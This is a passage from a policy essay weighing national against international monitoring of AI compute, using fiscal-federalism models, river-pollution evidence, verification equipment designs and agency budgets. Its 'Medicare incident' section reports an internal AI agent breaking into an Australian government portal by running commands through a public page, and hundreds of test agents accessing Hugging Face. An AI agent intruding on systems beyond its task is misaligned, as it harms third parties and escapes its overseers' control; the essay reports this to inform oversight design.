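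In the harshest version, one of the two representatives is chosen at random, with equal probability, to set policy. The winner considers only its own side and pays half the bill for everything, so it chooses 2m_i(1 − k)/p at home and 2m_i k/p in the other country. With the values of 3 and 1 and k = 0.2, monitoring in country 1 would be 4.8 if its own representative won and 0.4 if the other one did, compared with an ideal level of 2.6.

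The average result is so poor that bargaining beats national choice only when k is above about 0.38, nearly twice the threshold for a uniform rule. Even two identical countries, for which a uniform rule would be perfect, do better choosing for themselves than bargaining until k reaches about 0.32. Large spillovers improve the bargaining result because they give the winner a reason to care about monitoring in the other country.

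Representatives might instead cooperate and maximise their joint benefit, but then voters have a reason to choose them strategically. Simpson describes how the typical voter may prefer a representative whose views differ from the voter's own. For example, a country that wanted light monitoring might send a delegate who wanted none, expecting the compromise to be close to what it wanted.

The bargaining model was built for local services like roads and parks, and it fits monitoring imperfectly. A representative with power over road spending wants more of it at home, but a state with power in an inspectorate might want fewer inspections at home and more abroad, because inspections can disrupt its firms and expose their secrets. The amount of monitoring would still depend more on power than on need. Nuclear inspection shows some of this pattern, since the five nuclear-weapon states under the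 Non-Proliferation Treaty choose which civilian sites to offer to the IAEA, while the other members have to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

Negotiators who need everyone's consent may also agree on a weak rule. In the two-country example, country 2 would want a level of only 1 if there were no spillovers. Setting that level for both countries does worse than national choice until k reaches about 0.39. Koethenbuerger finds that larger spillovers don't always strengthen the case for centralising. If countries would spend more on their own than the centre would, larger spillovers let their residents gain more from each other's spending.

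### A common minimum

A weak rule does less harm if countries can exceed it. *Tobin Meets Oates* compares several ways of dividing responsibility for a service when people want everyone to have a decent amount of it. For a range of such preferences, the most efficient arrangement is a common minimum set by the central government, which local governments can top up from their own resources.

A common minimum also works well in the two-country example, where the spillover justifies it. At k = 0.2, a minimum of 1.4 would raise country 2 from 0.8 to 1.4, while country 1 would still choose 2.4. The table shows how far each arrangement's total benefit falls short of the ideal, in which a well-informed central body sets a separate level for each country. The minimum in each row is the best one for that spillover.

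| Spillover k | Each country chooses | One uniform rule | Minimum with national top-ups | Bargaining, winner decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 2.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 1.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.58 |

A well-chosen minimum never does worse than national choice or the uniform rule. A minimum of zero would leave the countries free to choose their own levels, and a minimum at the uniform level would still let country 1 go further. The central body also has to choose only one number, so it needs less information than it would to set a level for each country.

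The drawback is that the minimum burdens the country that cares least. At k = 0.2, it leaves country 2 worse off by 0.15 and country 1 better off by 0.34. Country 1 could compensate country 2 and still gain, but without compensation or pressure, country 2 has no reason to agree. Somebody would also have to check that country 2 was meeting the minimum.

### Subsidiarity in EU law

The EU has a legal test that resembles Oates's. Under the principle of subsidiarity (Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union), the EU may act in areas outside its exclusive powers only if member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim and the EU can achieve it better "by reason of the scale or effects of the proposed action". Scale corresponds roughly to Oates's cost savings, and effects to his spillovers. As in the theorem, the burden of argument is on the central authority.

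The test applies only once the member states have given the EU power over a subject. Aubrecht and Kovač, in *AI Regulation*, quote the preceding paragraph of the treaty, under which the states keep any powers they have not given the EU. Spillovers alone, however large, would therefore not let the EU inspect military data centres.

In practice, subsidiarity is looser than the theorem. The treaty gives no measure of how large the effects must be, and the EU's legislators make the first judgement about their own powers. If enough national parliaments object to a draft law, the Commission must reconsider it, but can then proceed. The AI Act's preamble uses the treaty's formula to justify acting at EU level.

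The test would give a fairly clear answer for some of the steps in monitoring compute. A shared chip registry would probably pass, given the mismatch between Malaysian and Chinese customs records. But national officials can inspect a building themselves, so the argument for outside inspectors has to be that other countries won't believe their findings, a problem Oates's theorem doesn't cover.

Outside Europe, the central authority that the theorem assumes is largely missing above the national level. *The principles and practice of federalism* (Boadway, 2006) identifies a strong central government as one of the features that distinguish a federation from an economic union. A UN agency would have less authority than the central body of either usually has. Economists comparing central and local provision generally assume that a central decision takes effect, but states might ignore a world rule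 on monitoring. Even a rule that was ideal in theory might then produce worse results than letting each state choose its own.

### Applications to AI regulation

A few writers have applied this reasoning to AI, mostly to AI rules in general and not to compute. In a working paper, Aubrecht and Kovač compare the EU and the United States using criteria from the law and economics scholar Roger Van den Bergh for weighing centralised against decentralised regulation. They conclude that the two systems have different attitudes to risk and that American AI regulation is more likely to cause harmful spillovers. They also think the decentralised American approach is more likely to produce new regulatory ideas that others could copy. Oates's basic theorem leaves out this benefit because it assumes that governments already know what works. This benefit could be significant for compute monitoring, where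 methods such as location tracking are still new.

Their evidence about attitudes to risk is weaker. They treat the absence of regulation as a sign of a taste for risk, and detailed advance rules as a sign of risk aversion. But a government might also regulate lightly because its own companies would bear most of the cost, even if its citizens were as worried as anyone else's. In the two-country model, a difference in costs and a difference in values would lead to different ideal levels of monitoring, and the laws alone are not enough to tell which difference explains them.

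Aubrecht and Kovač say that calling the EU centralised and the United States decentralised is too simple. The US government regulates military AI centrally, while EU member states keep broad control over how their armed forces and police use AI.

In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, Frazier argues from the US Constitution that the federal government should regulate the development of frontier models and that the states should regulate how people use them. His main practical reason is that a developer cannot afford to train a separate model for every state. He contrasts this with a California law on pig farming, which producers could satisfy by building new pens. If one state changes how a developer trains its model, the change reaches users everywhere, including those who had no vote on it.

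Frazier's point is about the spillovers of regulation itself, and it applies only partly to monitoring. Inspectors could visit data centres in Virginia every month and those in Norway once a year without developers having to train a second model. Monitoring therefore has less technical need to be uniform than rules on training do, and a central body could vary monitoring by country if its members agreed. The reporting of training runs is an exception, because regulators that pool their records of a run split across jurisdictions have to count operations in the same way.

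## How unmonitored compute in one country affects others

National monitoring becomes harder to defend as more of the harm it could prevent falls on people abroad. Developers often train an AI system in one country and deploy it in others (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), so a failure may harm people far from the data centre. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways risk crosses borders, including misuse at a distance, remote access to compute, the copying of systems and competitive pressure to take chances. Compute monitoring would help much more with some of these than with others.

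### How much a national regulator would monitor

Suppose a regulator counts only harm to its own citizens. Each inspection costs money and reduces the expected harm to the world, but by less each time, because the regulator visits the most worrying sites first. The world as a whole does best if inspections continue until the next one costs as much as the harm it prevents. The national regulator stops earlier, at the point where

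marginal cost = s × worldwide marginal harm

Marginal cost is the cost of one more inspection. Worldwide marginal harm is the expected harm that this inspection would prevent anywhere, and s is the share of that harm that would have fallen on the regulator's own country.

If an inspection costs $1 million, a country that considers only harm at home will pay for it only if it prevents at least $1 million of harm there. If the country would suffer a quarter of the worldwide harm, the inspection must prevent at least $4 million of harm worldwide. If it would suffer one hundredth, the inspection must prevent at least $100 million. That country would turn down an inspection that prevented $99 million of harm, because only $990,000 of that would be at home.

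The number of inspections the world loses depends on how quickly the value of each additional inspection falls. The table uses two invented patterns. In one, the nth inspection prevents $400 million divided by n in harm. In the other, the value falls in a straight line from $101 million at the start to $1 million at the 400th inspection.

| Share of harm counted | Stops when the next inspection prevents | Inspections, value falling as 1/n | Inspections, value falling in a straight line |
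|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $1 million | 400 | 400 |
| One quarter | $4 million | 100 | 388 |
| One hundredth | $100 million | 4 | 4 |

In the straight-line case, the country that bears a quarter of the harm skips only inspections that were barely worth making, and the world's net loss is about $18 million. In the other case, the loss is about $250 million. The country that bears one hundredth of the harm carries out almost no inspections in either case.

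If harm were proportional to economic output, the United States would bear about a quarter of it and the Netherlands about 1%. If it were proportional to population, the US share would be only about 4%. On either measure, the spillover problem is smaller with most of the world's chips in the United States than if small states had the same chips, but it is probably still large. In the two-country example, a uniform rule began to outperform national choice when country 1 still kept 92% of the benefit of its own monitoring and country 2 kept 57%.

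A country that would bear only a small share of the harm may still have reason to monitor if the total harm is enormous. An inspection that lowered the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by one in a million would be worth $100 million to the world. It would be worth $25 million to the country with a quarter share and $1 million, the same as its cost, to the country with a hundredth. A selfish government that took such a catastrophe seriously would therefore do a good deal of monitoring, but it would have much less reason to prevent moderate harms that fell mostly on foreigners.

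### The Medicare incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that uses tools such as web access to carry out a task in many steps, broke into an Australian government website. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government site.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server through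 the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

The known damage was slight. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the portal did not contain any. But the Australian government had not noticed the intrusion. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to a mailbox for security tip-offs from the public, which staff checked the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the intrusion nine days after the email.

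Compute monitoring would almost certainly have missed the break-in. The usage records that Heim and colleagues would rely on show only the type and size of a job. An agent doing web research runs as inference, and one run among billions uses a tiny part of a developer's capacity. An inspector who had counted every chip and checked every usage record would have seen OpenAI running its own models as usual. Catching the break-in required the agent's logs or network traffic, and preventing it required limits on what the agent could do online.

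Monitoring could have helped indirectly. A regulator that knew where a developer was running unreleased models could have required it to keep logs, filter the agents' connections and report intrusions within days. Those duties might have shortened the 83-day delay. But a US regulator that counted only harm to Americans would have had little reason to impose them to protect an Australian website. Even if California's reporting law had covered the incident, the report would have gone to a California state office.

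A larger incident followed in July. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and some of them accessed Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency, says these included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Hugging Face is based in New York, so this is weaker evidence of harm crossing borders, although people around the world depend on the platform. Even 1,200 agents would be hard to identify from their compute use at a company that serves hundreds of millions of people.

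OpenAI did not intend the intrusions in either incident. Deliberate misuse can also cross borders, as when someone in one country uses a model running in another to attack a third. Usage records are no better at identifying these attacks than the unintended intrusions. Compute monitoring is more useful earlier, when it can alert governments to a large training run in time for somebody to test the model before its release.

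### Relocation and remote use

A developer that dislikes one country's inspections could move its training to another country. *AI Governance Day*, a report from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, names this as a risk for both compute providers and developers. Marwala's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) warns that companies and governments could exploit fragmented rules. Neither source offers measurements, and there seems to be very little evidence on how often developers move frontier training to avoid oversight.

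Developers care where they build, and modelling of delays by Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggests that a slow inspection regime could drive projects away. But routine visits and record checks cost little compared with a data centre worth billions of dollars, and power, land and construction time probably matter far more to its owner. Limits on how many chips a company may have would give it a much stronger reason to leave. Chinese companies' heavy use of foreign data centres fits this, since it stems from a lack of access to the best chips at home and has little to do with inspection.

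Customers can rent compute abroad more easily than they can move there, and controls on chip purchases don't stop them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that US providers gather information on their customers, look for fraud, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. It also calls for the United States to get other countries to align with the scheme. Otherwise, a customer who failed a US provider's checks could try a provider in another country.

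Remote use of chips also splits oversight between two countries. The host country can demand the provider's records but may have no authority over the foreign developer, and most of the people at risk probably live elsewhere. The developer's home regulator can question the company's managers but cannot enter the data centre. If a developer spreads training across sites in several countries, each country may count only the part done on its own territory.

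### What studies of rivers suggest

There is better evidence on whether officials are more lenient when outsiders bear the harm, and some of the best comes from rivers. Sigman (2001), *International Spillovers And Water Quality In Rivers*, used UN monitoring data to compare international rivers with domestic ones. The results suggested that countries might be adding substantially to pollution in shared rivers by ignoring the harm to their neighbours, but the estimates were sensitive to whether the analysis controlled for other differences between countries.

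Sigman avoided much of that problem in *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies* (2004). The US Clean Water Act lets states take over issuing and enforcing pollution permits from the federal government, and states did so at different times. Using data from about 500 river stations between 1973 and 1995, she compared water quality at the same station before and after a state upstream took control. An index of five common pollutants was 4% worse downstream of states that had taken control. She estimated the cost to people downstream at $17 million in 1983. The index was 6% worse where a river formed the border between states, but that result was less robust.

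Her result doesn't contradict the studies that Oates cites, because she looked specifically at places where the harm fell on somebody else. The states she studied were also subject to federal standards, but they had considerable discretion in writing permits, and federal officials found it very hard to take the powers back.

Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, used the splitting of Brazilian counties to study river pollution near borders. The number of counties rose from 3,991 in 1980 to 5,507 in 2000, so a monitoring station could end up closer to a border without moving. Using 5,989 measurements from 372 pairs of stations, they found that pollution rose by 1.5–3% for each kilometre closer a river came to the border where it left the county. At a constant rate, that would compound to 16–34% over ten kilometres. Each additional border along the river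 raised pollution by 3%.

Satellite images of lights at night suggest that this happened because counties allowed more settlement near rivers in their downstream areas, where more of the waste would flow into other counties. Lipscomb and Mobarak also found that borders had a weaker effect where counties could coordinate more easily.

Dams show a similar pattern between countries. In *Damming the Commons*, Olmstead and Sigman (2015) found that dams were more common some distance upstream of foreign countries. They also found some evidence that water treaties and multinational financing reduced the effect.

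These studies of river pollution make it plausible that governments would also neglect AI risks to foreigners, and that coordination would help. Their percentages don't apply to compute, because a river carries pollution in one direction and dilutes it along the way, whereas a model can do as much damage on the other side of the world as next door. Putting a data centre near the border therefore wouldn't protect the host's own citizens. Each country can also both harm the others and be harmed by them, which could make a bargain easier than it is between an upstream and a downstream country.

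One result in this literature doesn't fit the analogy well. A study of pulp and paper plants by Gray and Shadbegian, which Sigman cites, found that plants polluted more where more of the benefit of controlling pollution would have gone to people in other states. But it found no border effect in how regulators monitored the plants. If compute is similar, national regulators might count chips diligently but be lenient about what they find.

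### Copied models and pressure on rivals

Once a model is trained, its developer can release the parameters for anyone to download, or a thief can steal them. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take up 400 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. It could be copied over a connection of 10 gigabits a second in less than six minutes. It would fit in the memory of a single server with eight H100s, although training it took 2,000 times as many chips.

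Once copies of a model are circulating, other countries have little chance of controlling it by monitoring their own data centres. They depend on the country where it was trained to have noticed the training run and made sure that someone tested and secured the model. That country bears only part of the harm if it doesn't. Monitoring still has some use later, because running thousands of copies at once takes a lot of hardware, but a small group with one server would probably escape notice.

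Pressure on rivals can cause harm without any accident or theft. If developers in one country skip safety tests to release their models sooner, developers elsewhere may lose customers by waiting. Their governments may then relax the rules or refuse to sign a binding agreement. Monitoring can reduce this pressure if it shows that a feared rival has few chips or has not started a large run. It can also add to the pressure by confirming that the rival is ahead. For monitoring to reassure another government, that government has to see the findings and believe them, so a secret national register would not reassure it.

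### Benefits that cross borders

People abroad also gain from a country's compute. Developers sell them cheap AI services, and researchers everywhere can use published safety findings. OpenAI was late in emailing Services Australia, but it did tell the agency about a security hole that somebody else might have found first. Better monitoring methods would spread the same way, so each government has a reason to let others pay for developing them.

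A regulator that ignores foreign benefits can be too strict. Suppose a rule costs $1 million to run, prevents $8 million of harm worldwide and, by delaying a release, deprives the world of $8 million in services. The rule leaves the world $1 million worse off. But a country that runs the rule, and would have suffered a quarter of the harm and enjoyed a tenth of the services, avoids $2 million of harm and loses only $1.8 million, made up of $0.8 million in services and the $1 million running cost, so it adopts the rule. The US suspension of Anthropic's model, which also cut off foreign users, shows how this could happen.

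Countries that host large developers are more likely to regulate compute too little than too much, because they collect much of the profit and tax revenue while the harm is spread more widely. Benefits to other countries are a weak argument against monitoring, since monitoring by itself causes very little delay. Those benefits matter much more for allocation, because limiting compute directly reduces what developers can offer.

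### Four tests for international governance

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, use four tests to judge which parts of AI governance states have reason to handle together. They ask whether there are spillovers across borders, whether firms could relocate to avoid strict rules, whether some countries lack the capacity to govern AI well, and whether national rules need to be compatible. *Position* (2026), which argues for common technical standards, gives an example of incompatible rules. One country may class a system as low risk and another as high risk, so its developer has to go through duplicate assessments.

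Dennis and colleagues applied the tests to nine policy areas. They found strong benefits from international work on oversight of compute providers, content provenance (tracing where content came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management protocols. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation. The Centre for Future Generations, one of the partner organisations, concludes in its summary, *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, that governments should handle these four areas nationally or with less international involvement.

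Several factors help explain the strong result for provider oversight. Providers serve foreign customers, who can buy compute elsewhere if one country checks them too closely. Few regulators have staff who can interpret usage records, and a provider with data centres in thirty countries would not want to keep those records in a different format for each.

The weaker result for chip distribution is more surprising, given the gap between Malaysian and Chinese customs records. This may be because distribution is largely about who gets the chips. A few governments control the supply and can restrict exports without much help, and buyers and sellers often want opposite things. A shared register that only recorded where chips went could still be worthwhile.

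The Medicare incident supports the strong rating for incident monitoring. An agreed channel between governments would have suited OpenAI's warning better than a public mailbox, and governments could set one up without counting chips.

These ratings are expert judgements about the benefits of coordination, so a high rating doesn't show that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists drawbacks including limits on sovereignty, fewer chances to experiment with different rules, and long negotiations between countries with different priorities.

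## Which monitoring tasks cost less when done nationally

Cost is another common reason for leaving compute monitoring to national governments. They already have legal powers, local staff and some contact with the companies, whereas an international body would start with very little. This is a good argument for only some monitoring tasks, depending largely on who already holds the information and whether the same work would serve every country.

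The table covers the six steps of monitoring and three supporting tasks. The last column is about cost only, not whether other governments would believe the result.

| Task | Who already holds the information | Legal power needed | Probably cheaper for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering chips | Chip makers, distributors, server makers, customs | Duty to report sales and resales | A shared registry |
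| Declaring data centres | Operators, grid companies, planning offices | Duty to declare | National regulators |
| Reporting training runs | Developers | Duty to report | National regulators |
| Checking workloads | Cloud providers | Power to demand business records | National regulators |
| Inspecting sites | Operators | Right of entry | National regulators |
| Acting on a breach | Whoever did the checking | Fines, court orders, prosecution | National regulators |
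| Searching by satellite | Image companies, intelligence agencies | Usually none | A shared body |
| Developing test methods | Developers, research institutes | None | A shared body |
| Designing trusted equipment | Chip makers, laboratories | Consent to install it | A shared body |

### Tasks that suit national regulators

A developer that plans a large training run knows how many chips it will use and for how long, so filing a report costs it little, whoever receives it. Enforcing the duty to report costs more, because it takes a law, a court and officials who can question an implausible figure. An international body would need its members to pass that law anyway. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a system in which developers notify either their host government or an international body before training, and compute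 providers check for the notification before granting access. In both versions, someone has to require the provider to refuse a customer, and the host country can do that most easily.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check the compute figures companies report. The cheapest check would use cloud providers' billing and hardware records, a method Ansari rates as ready to use.

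Software can then sort jobs by type. In research that Ansari cites, it recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, though the data came from operators who were not trying to disguise their jobs. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were AI training and the software misjudged 5% of each kind, it would correctly flag 95 training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs, so more than four-fifths of its warnings would be false. Staff would have to follow up the warnings with the provider and perhaps the customer, in the local language and under local privacy law. A national regulator could probably do this for much less than an office abroad could.

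Identity checks also cost less when done nationally. They involve finding out who really owns a customer company, and the company registers and tax records that would help are national.

A domestic inspector with a warrant can arrive at a data centre unannounced. Foreign inspectors need a treaty, visas and usually an escort, which cost money and give notice of the visit. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. The inspector can still count chips and compare serial numbers with a registry, and local officials can do that as well as foreign inspectors.

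National governments have the clearest advantage in punishing breaches, because only they can send people to prison. The head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, told Congress that the bureau's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). One settlement over chipmaking equipment came to $252 million. The bureau's agents also helped secure the indictment of three people in a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia. An international inspectorate could have reported that scheme but would have needed a state to prosecute it.

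National monitoring gets more expensive once the chips leave the country. The bureau had 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad in July 2026 and asked for money to raise that to 65. These officials have to cover all exports under US control, including many unrelated to AI. A Malaysian official could presumably visit a Malaysian data centre more cheaply than an American posted there, if the Malaysian government wanted the data centre inspected.

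### Tasks that suit a shared body

The same few companies make and sell AI chips worldwide, so thirty national registries would collect many of the same records and have to reconcile them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a single registry in which producers, sellers and resellers would log each transfer, and eventually a unique identifier for every advanced chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes finding chips already sold by collecting several years of sales records from firms such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. Each country would still need a law requiring its own firms to report.

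Sales records would identify most of the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner from public sources. Epoch AI's separate catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the chips. The registry could therefore run centrally, but it would depend on operators to declare where their chips are and on national officials to check those declarations.

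Poorer countries would save the most from sharing monitoring resources. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends international funding or technical help for states with little regulatory capacity. Otherwise, a country with one large data centre might have to pay for its own registry, laboratory and team of specialists to monitor it.

Satellites are mainly useful for monitoring other countries, because a government can find a large data centre at home by asking the grid company. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. One set of images and one team of analysts could serve any number of countries. The United States and China would probably keep using their own satellites whatever a shared body did, so other members would get most of the saving.

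Electricity data is a more mixed case, because a national regulator can demand meter readings from grid companies and data centre operators, but the method for interpreting them would be much the same everywhere. That method is still immature. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study had measured how often power readings would wrongly suggest AI training. By September, the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* cited early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use help to tell training from other computing.

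Countries would save little money by sharing a network to track the location of chips. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers, which time the replies from chips, would cost less than $1 million over several years. At that price, thirty countries could each build their own for less than $30 million in total. But each network would need servers near the chips, and therefore in other countries, so the governments would have to cooperate anyway.

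Work on test methods is limited by how few people can develop them. Once one institute has worked out how to measure a dangerous capability or count the operations in a training run, others can copy the method at almost no cost. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as very thin. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office has had trouble recruiting and that two rounds of hiring brought in 27 technology specialists. If twenty countries each wanted that many, they would need 540 in total.

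### The cost of secrecy

National inspectors can often look directly at a company's records, and their own country can prosecute them if they leak what they see. Foreign inspectors may go home to a government that would like to use that information. The country under inspection bears most of this secrecy risk, which doesn't appear in an inspectorate's budget.

According to an article in War on the Rocks, a monitor checking whether a training run stayed below a FLOP threshold might also learn how quickly a state can mobilise compute, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading developer organises its training. An analyst might work out the timing of a laboratory's experiments even from a bare series of compliance reports, by combining them with satellite images, hiring data and publications. The inspected state also has to worry about what better AI systems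 could infer from the same data in ten years.

Concerns about secrecy helped prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Early that year, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each visit was also a chance to spy. The two sides had other differences too. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

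Choosing inspectors from a suitable country can reduce the risk that inspections expose secrets. The Lowy Institute argues that a country without frontier developers is a better verifier because it has no companies to favour and little use for a rival's methods. It proposes Australia but concedes that Beijing would not see an American ally as neutral. By contrast, a national regulator in the United States or China can keep its own country's secrets but has a motive to be lenient.

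### How verification equipment would work

Another way to limit what monitoring reveals is to use equipment that checks one narrow fact and keeps everything else private. Trager (2025, *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*) distinguishes between developers checking a system they control and outsiders checking somebody else's. Outsiders face the same technical problems and also the problem of trust. The extra equipment is therefore needed largely because of distrust, and a national regulator with access to the records could do without much of it.

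*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the operator first stores detailed records of what its chips do. The operator gives the verifier only a commitment to each record, which can be a short code calculated from it. The code doesn't reveal what the record contains, but it will no longer match if the operator changes the record.

Later, the verifier picks some records at random, and the operator loads them into a secure computer. The computer checks them, for example by repeating part of the calculation, and reports the result in a format both sides agreed on beforehand. The result might be whether the sample matches the declared training run. The verifier never sees the model, the data or the code.

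Random sampling keeps the amount of checking small. If a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of missing every false one is about

(1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false and the computer checks 300, the chance that it finds no false ones is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. That chance is nearly the same whether the operator has a hundred thousand records or a hundred million, so checking a huge data centre needn't take many more samples than checking a small one. This assumes that the computer detects every false record it checks and that the operator recorded all its work.

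Measuring devices would test the second assumption. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses power meters and network taps, which read the data passing between chips. If the declared jobs should have used 6,500 megawatt-hours in a month and the meter shows 7,200, the operator would need to explain the difference.

What a meter can show depends on its accuracy and on that of the estimate it is compared with. For a cluster of 10,000 H100s, a combined error of 5% over a month equals a day and a half of the cluster's work, or about 5 × 10²³ operations, a twentieth of the EU's threshold for a single model. Over a year, it equals about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than half the threshold. A meter alone might be enough for a coarse monthly check, but a stricter rule would need other evidence too.

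Baker and colleagues therefore propose six largely separate layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use the network taps and the meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. Ideally, each layer could verify compliance by itself, so a weakness in one would not ruin the whole system. The researchers limit their analysis to operations that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which spares small users the expense and intrusion.

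The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that the parties jointly build and guard neutral data centres for the most sensitive checks. These centres would add a good deal to the cost, and a purely national system would not need them.

### How ready the equipment is

The layers that rely on people are closest to ready. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple, with plenty of precedents, though nobody knows how well they would work in a state determined to keep a secret. They judge that the technical layers will not be dependable against such a state until researchers make substantial progress on many problems.

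Ansari rated 20 hardware-based tools for monitoring, verification and enforcement. Most of the ready tools, including cloud records, export controls and reporting duties, suit domestic regulators. Physical inspection is also ready. The least mature tools are those most needed for a treaty between rivals, such as meters inside chips that count operations, and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model.

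Ansari cites an estimate that tools built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips. If the work had begun when Ansari published in April 2026, these tools would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034. Confidential computing, which keeps data private from the machine's operator while the data is being processed, already exists on the H100. But Ansari considers it better suited to checks on a single chip than to a frontier run, which may use thousands of chips.

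The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for hardware that states could use to verify each other's compliance range from tens of millions of dollars and two years, including production at scale, to "total impossibility". The lowest estimate would be cheap by the standards of arms control. If the hardware can't be built, states would have to rely on inspectors, informants and satellites.

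Very few people work on treaty verification, so parallel national projects could also spread the expertise too thinly. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* (Cankaya) reports on a workshop on the subject that drew around 40 people, and describes it as the first of its kind. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises a broader meeting in May 2026 that drew over 100 researchers and engineers.

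Research on this equipment would have some value even without a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that many of the tools also work for domestic regulation. A government that doubts a developer's reports could use a tamper-resistant meter, for example, so only part of the development cost should count against the international option.

### What comparable agencies cost

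There seems to be no published estimate of the full cost of monitoring compute worldwide. Existing agencies give a rough sense of scale, although none does quite this job.

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, out of a regular operating budget of €436.1 million. The IAEA reports that it carried out more than 3,000 verifications in the field at more than 1,300 sites in 2024. At the 2026 budget, that is about €57,000 per verification, or €130,000 per site. Nuclear Engineering International reports that IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 days on site in 2023, or about €12,000 of the same budget per day. An extra visit would cost less than these averages, because the budget also pays for work away from the sites.

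Covering the 451 promising AI sites that Xie and colleagues identified would cost about €60 million a year at the IAEA's average cost per site. This is only a rough guide to scale, because chips are not nuclear material and the figure excludes the cost of developing new equipment. Still, it suggests that even a modest group of countries could afford to visit large AI sites.

An international body's budget can also be low because its members won't pay for more. The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is the same in cash terms as in 2025, although its director general expects the number of nuclear facilities under inspection to grow rapidly. Members rejected an increase to match inflation.

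The US Bureau of Industry and Security has more money than the IAEA's verification programme. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) puts the bureau's budget at $235 million for the 2026 financial year and its request for 2027 at $450 million. The request would pay for 1,077 positions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. Kessler said the enforcement unit had $122 million for 299 positions in 2026, about $408,000 each, and that he wanted $301 million for 669. He was asking for this money when he told Congress that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". But the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the bureau had no long-term plan for working out how many staff it needs.

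The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that 71 people work in the two units that oversee compliance and the risks of advanced models, and that about 40 more posts are expected there during 2027, which would bring the total to around 110. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare.

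Britain's AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff. It tests models and does research, but it has no power to inspect data centres. Australia's new institute has A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, according to the Lowy Institute.

### Whether local monitoring is cheaper overall

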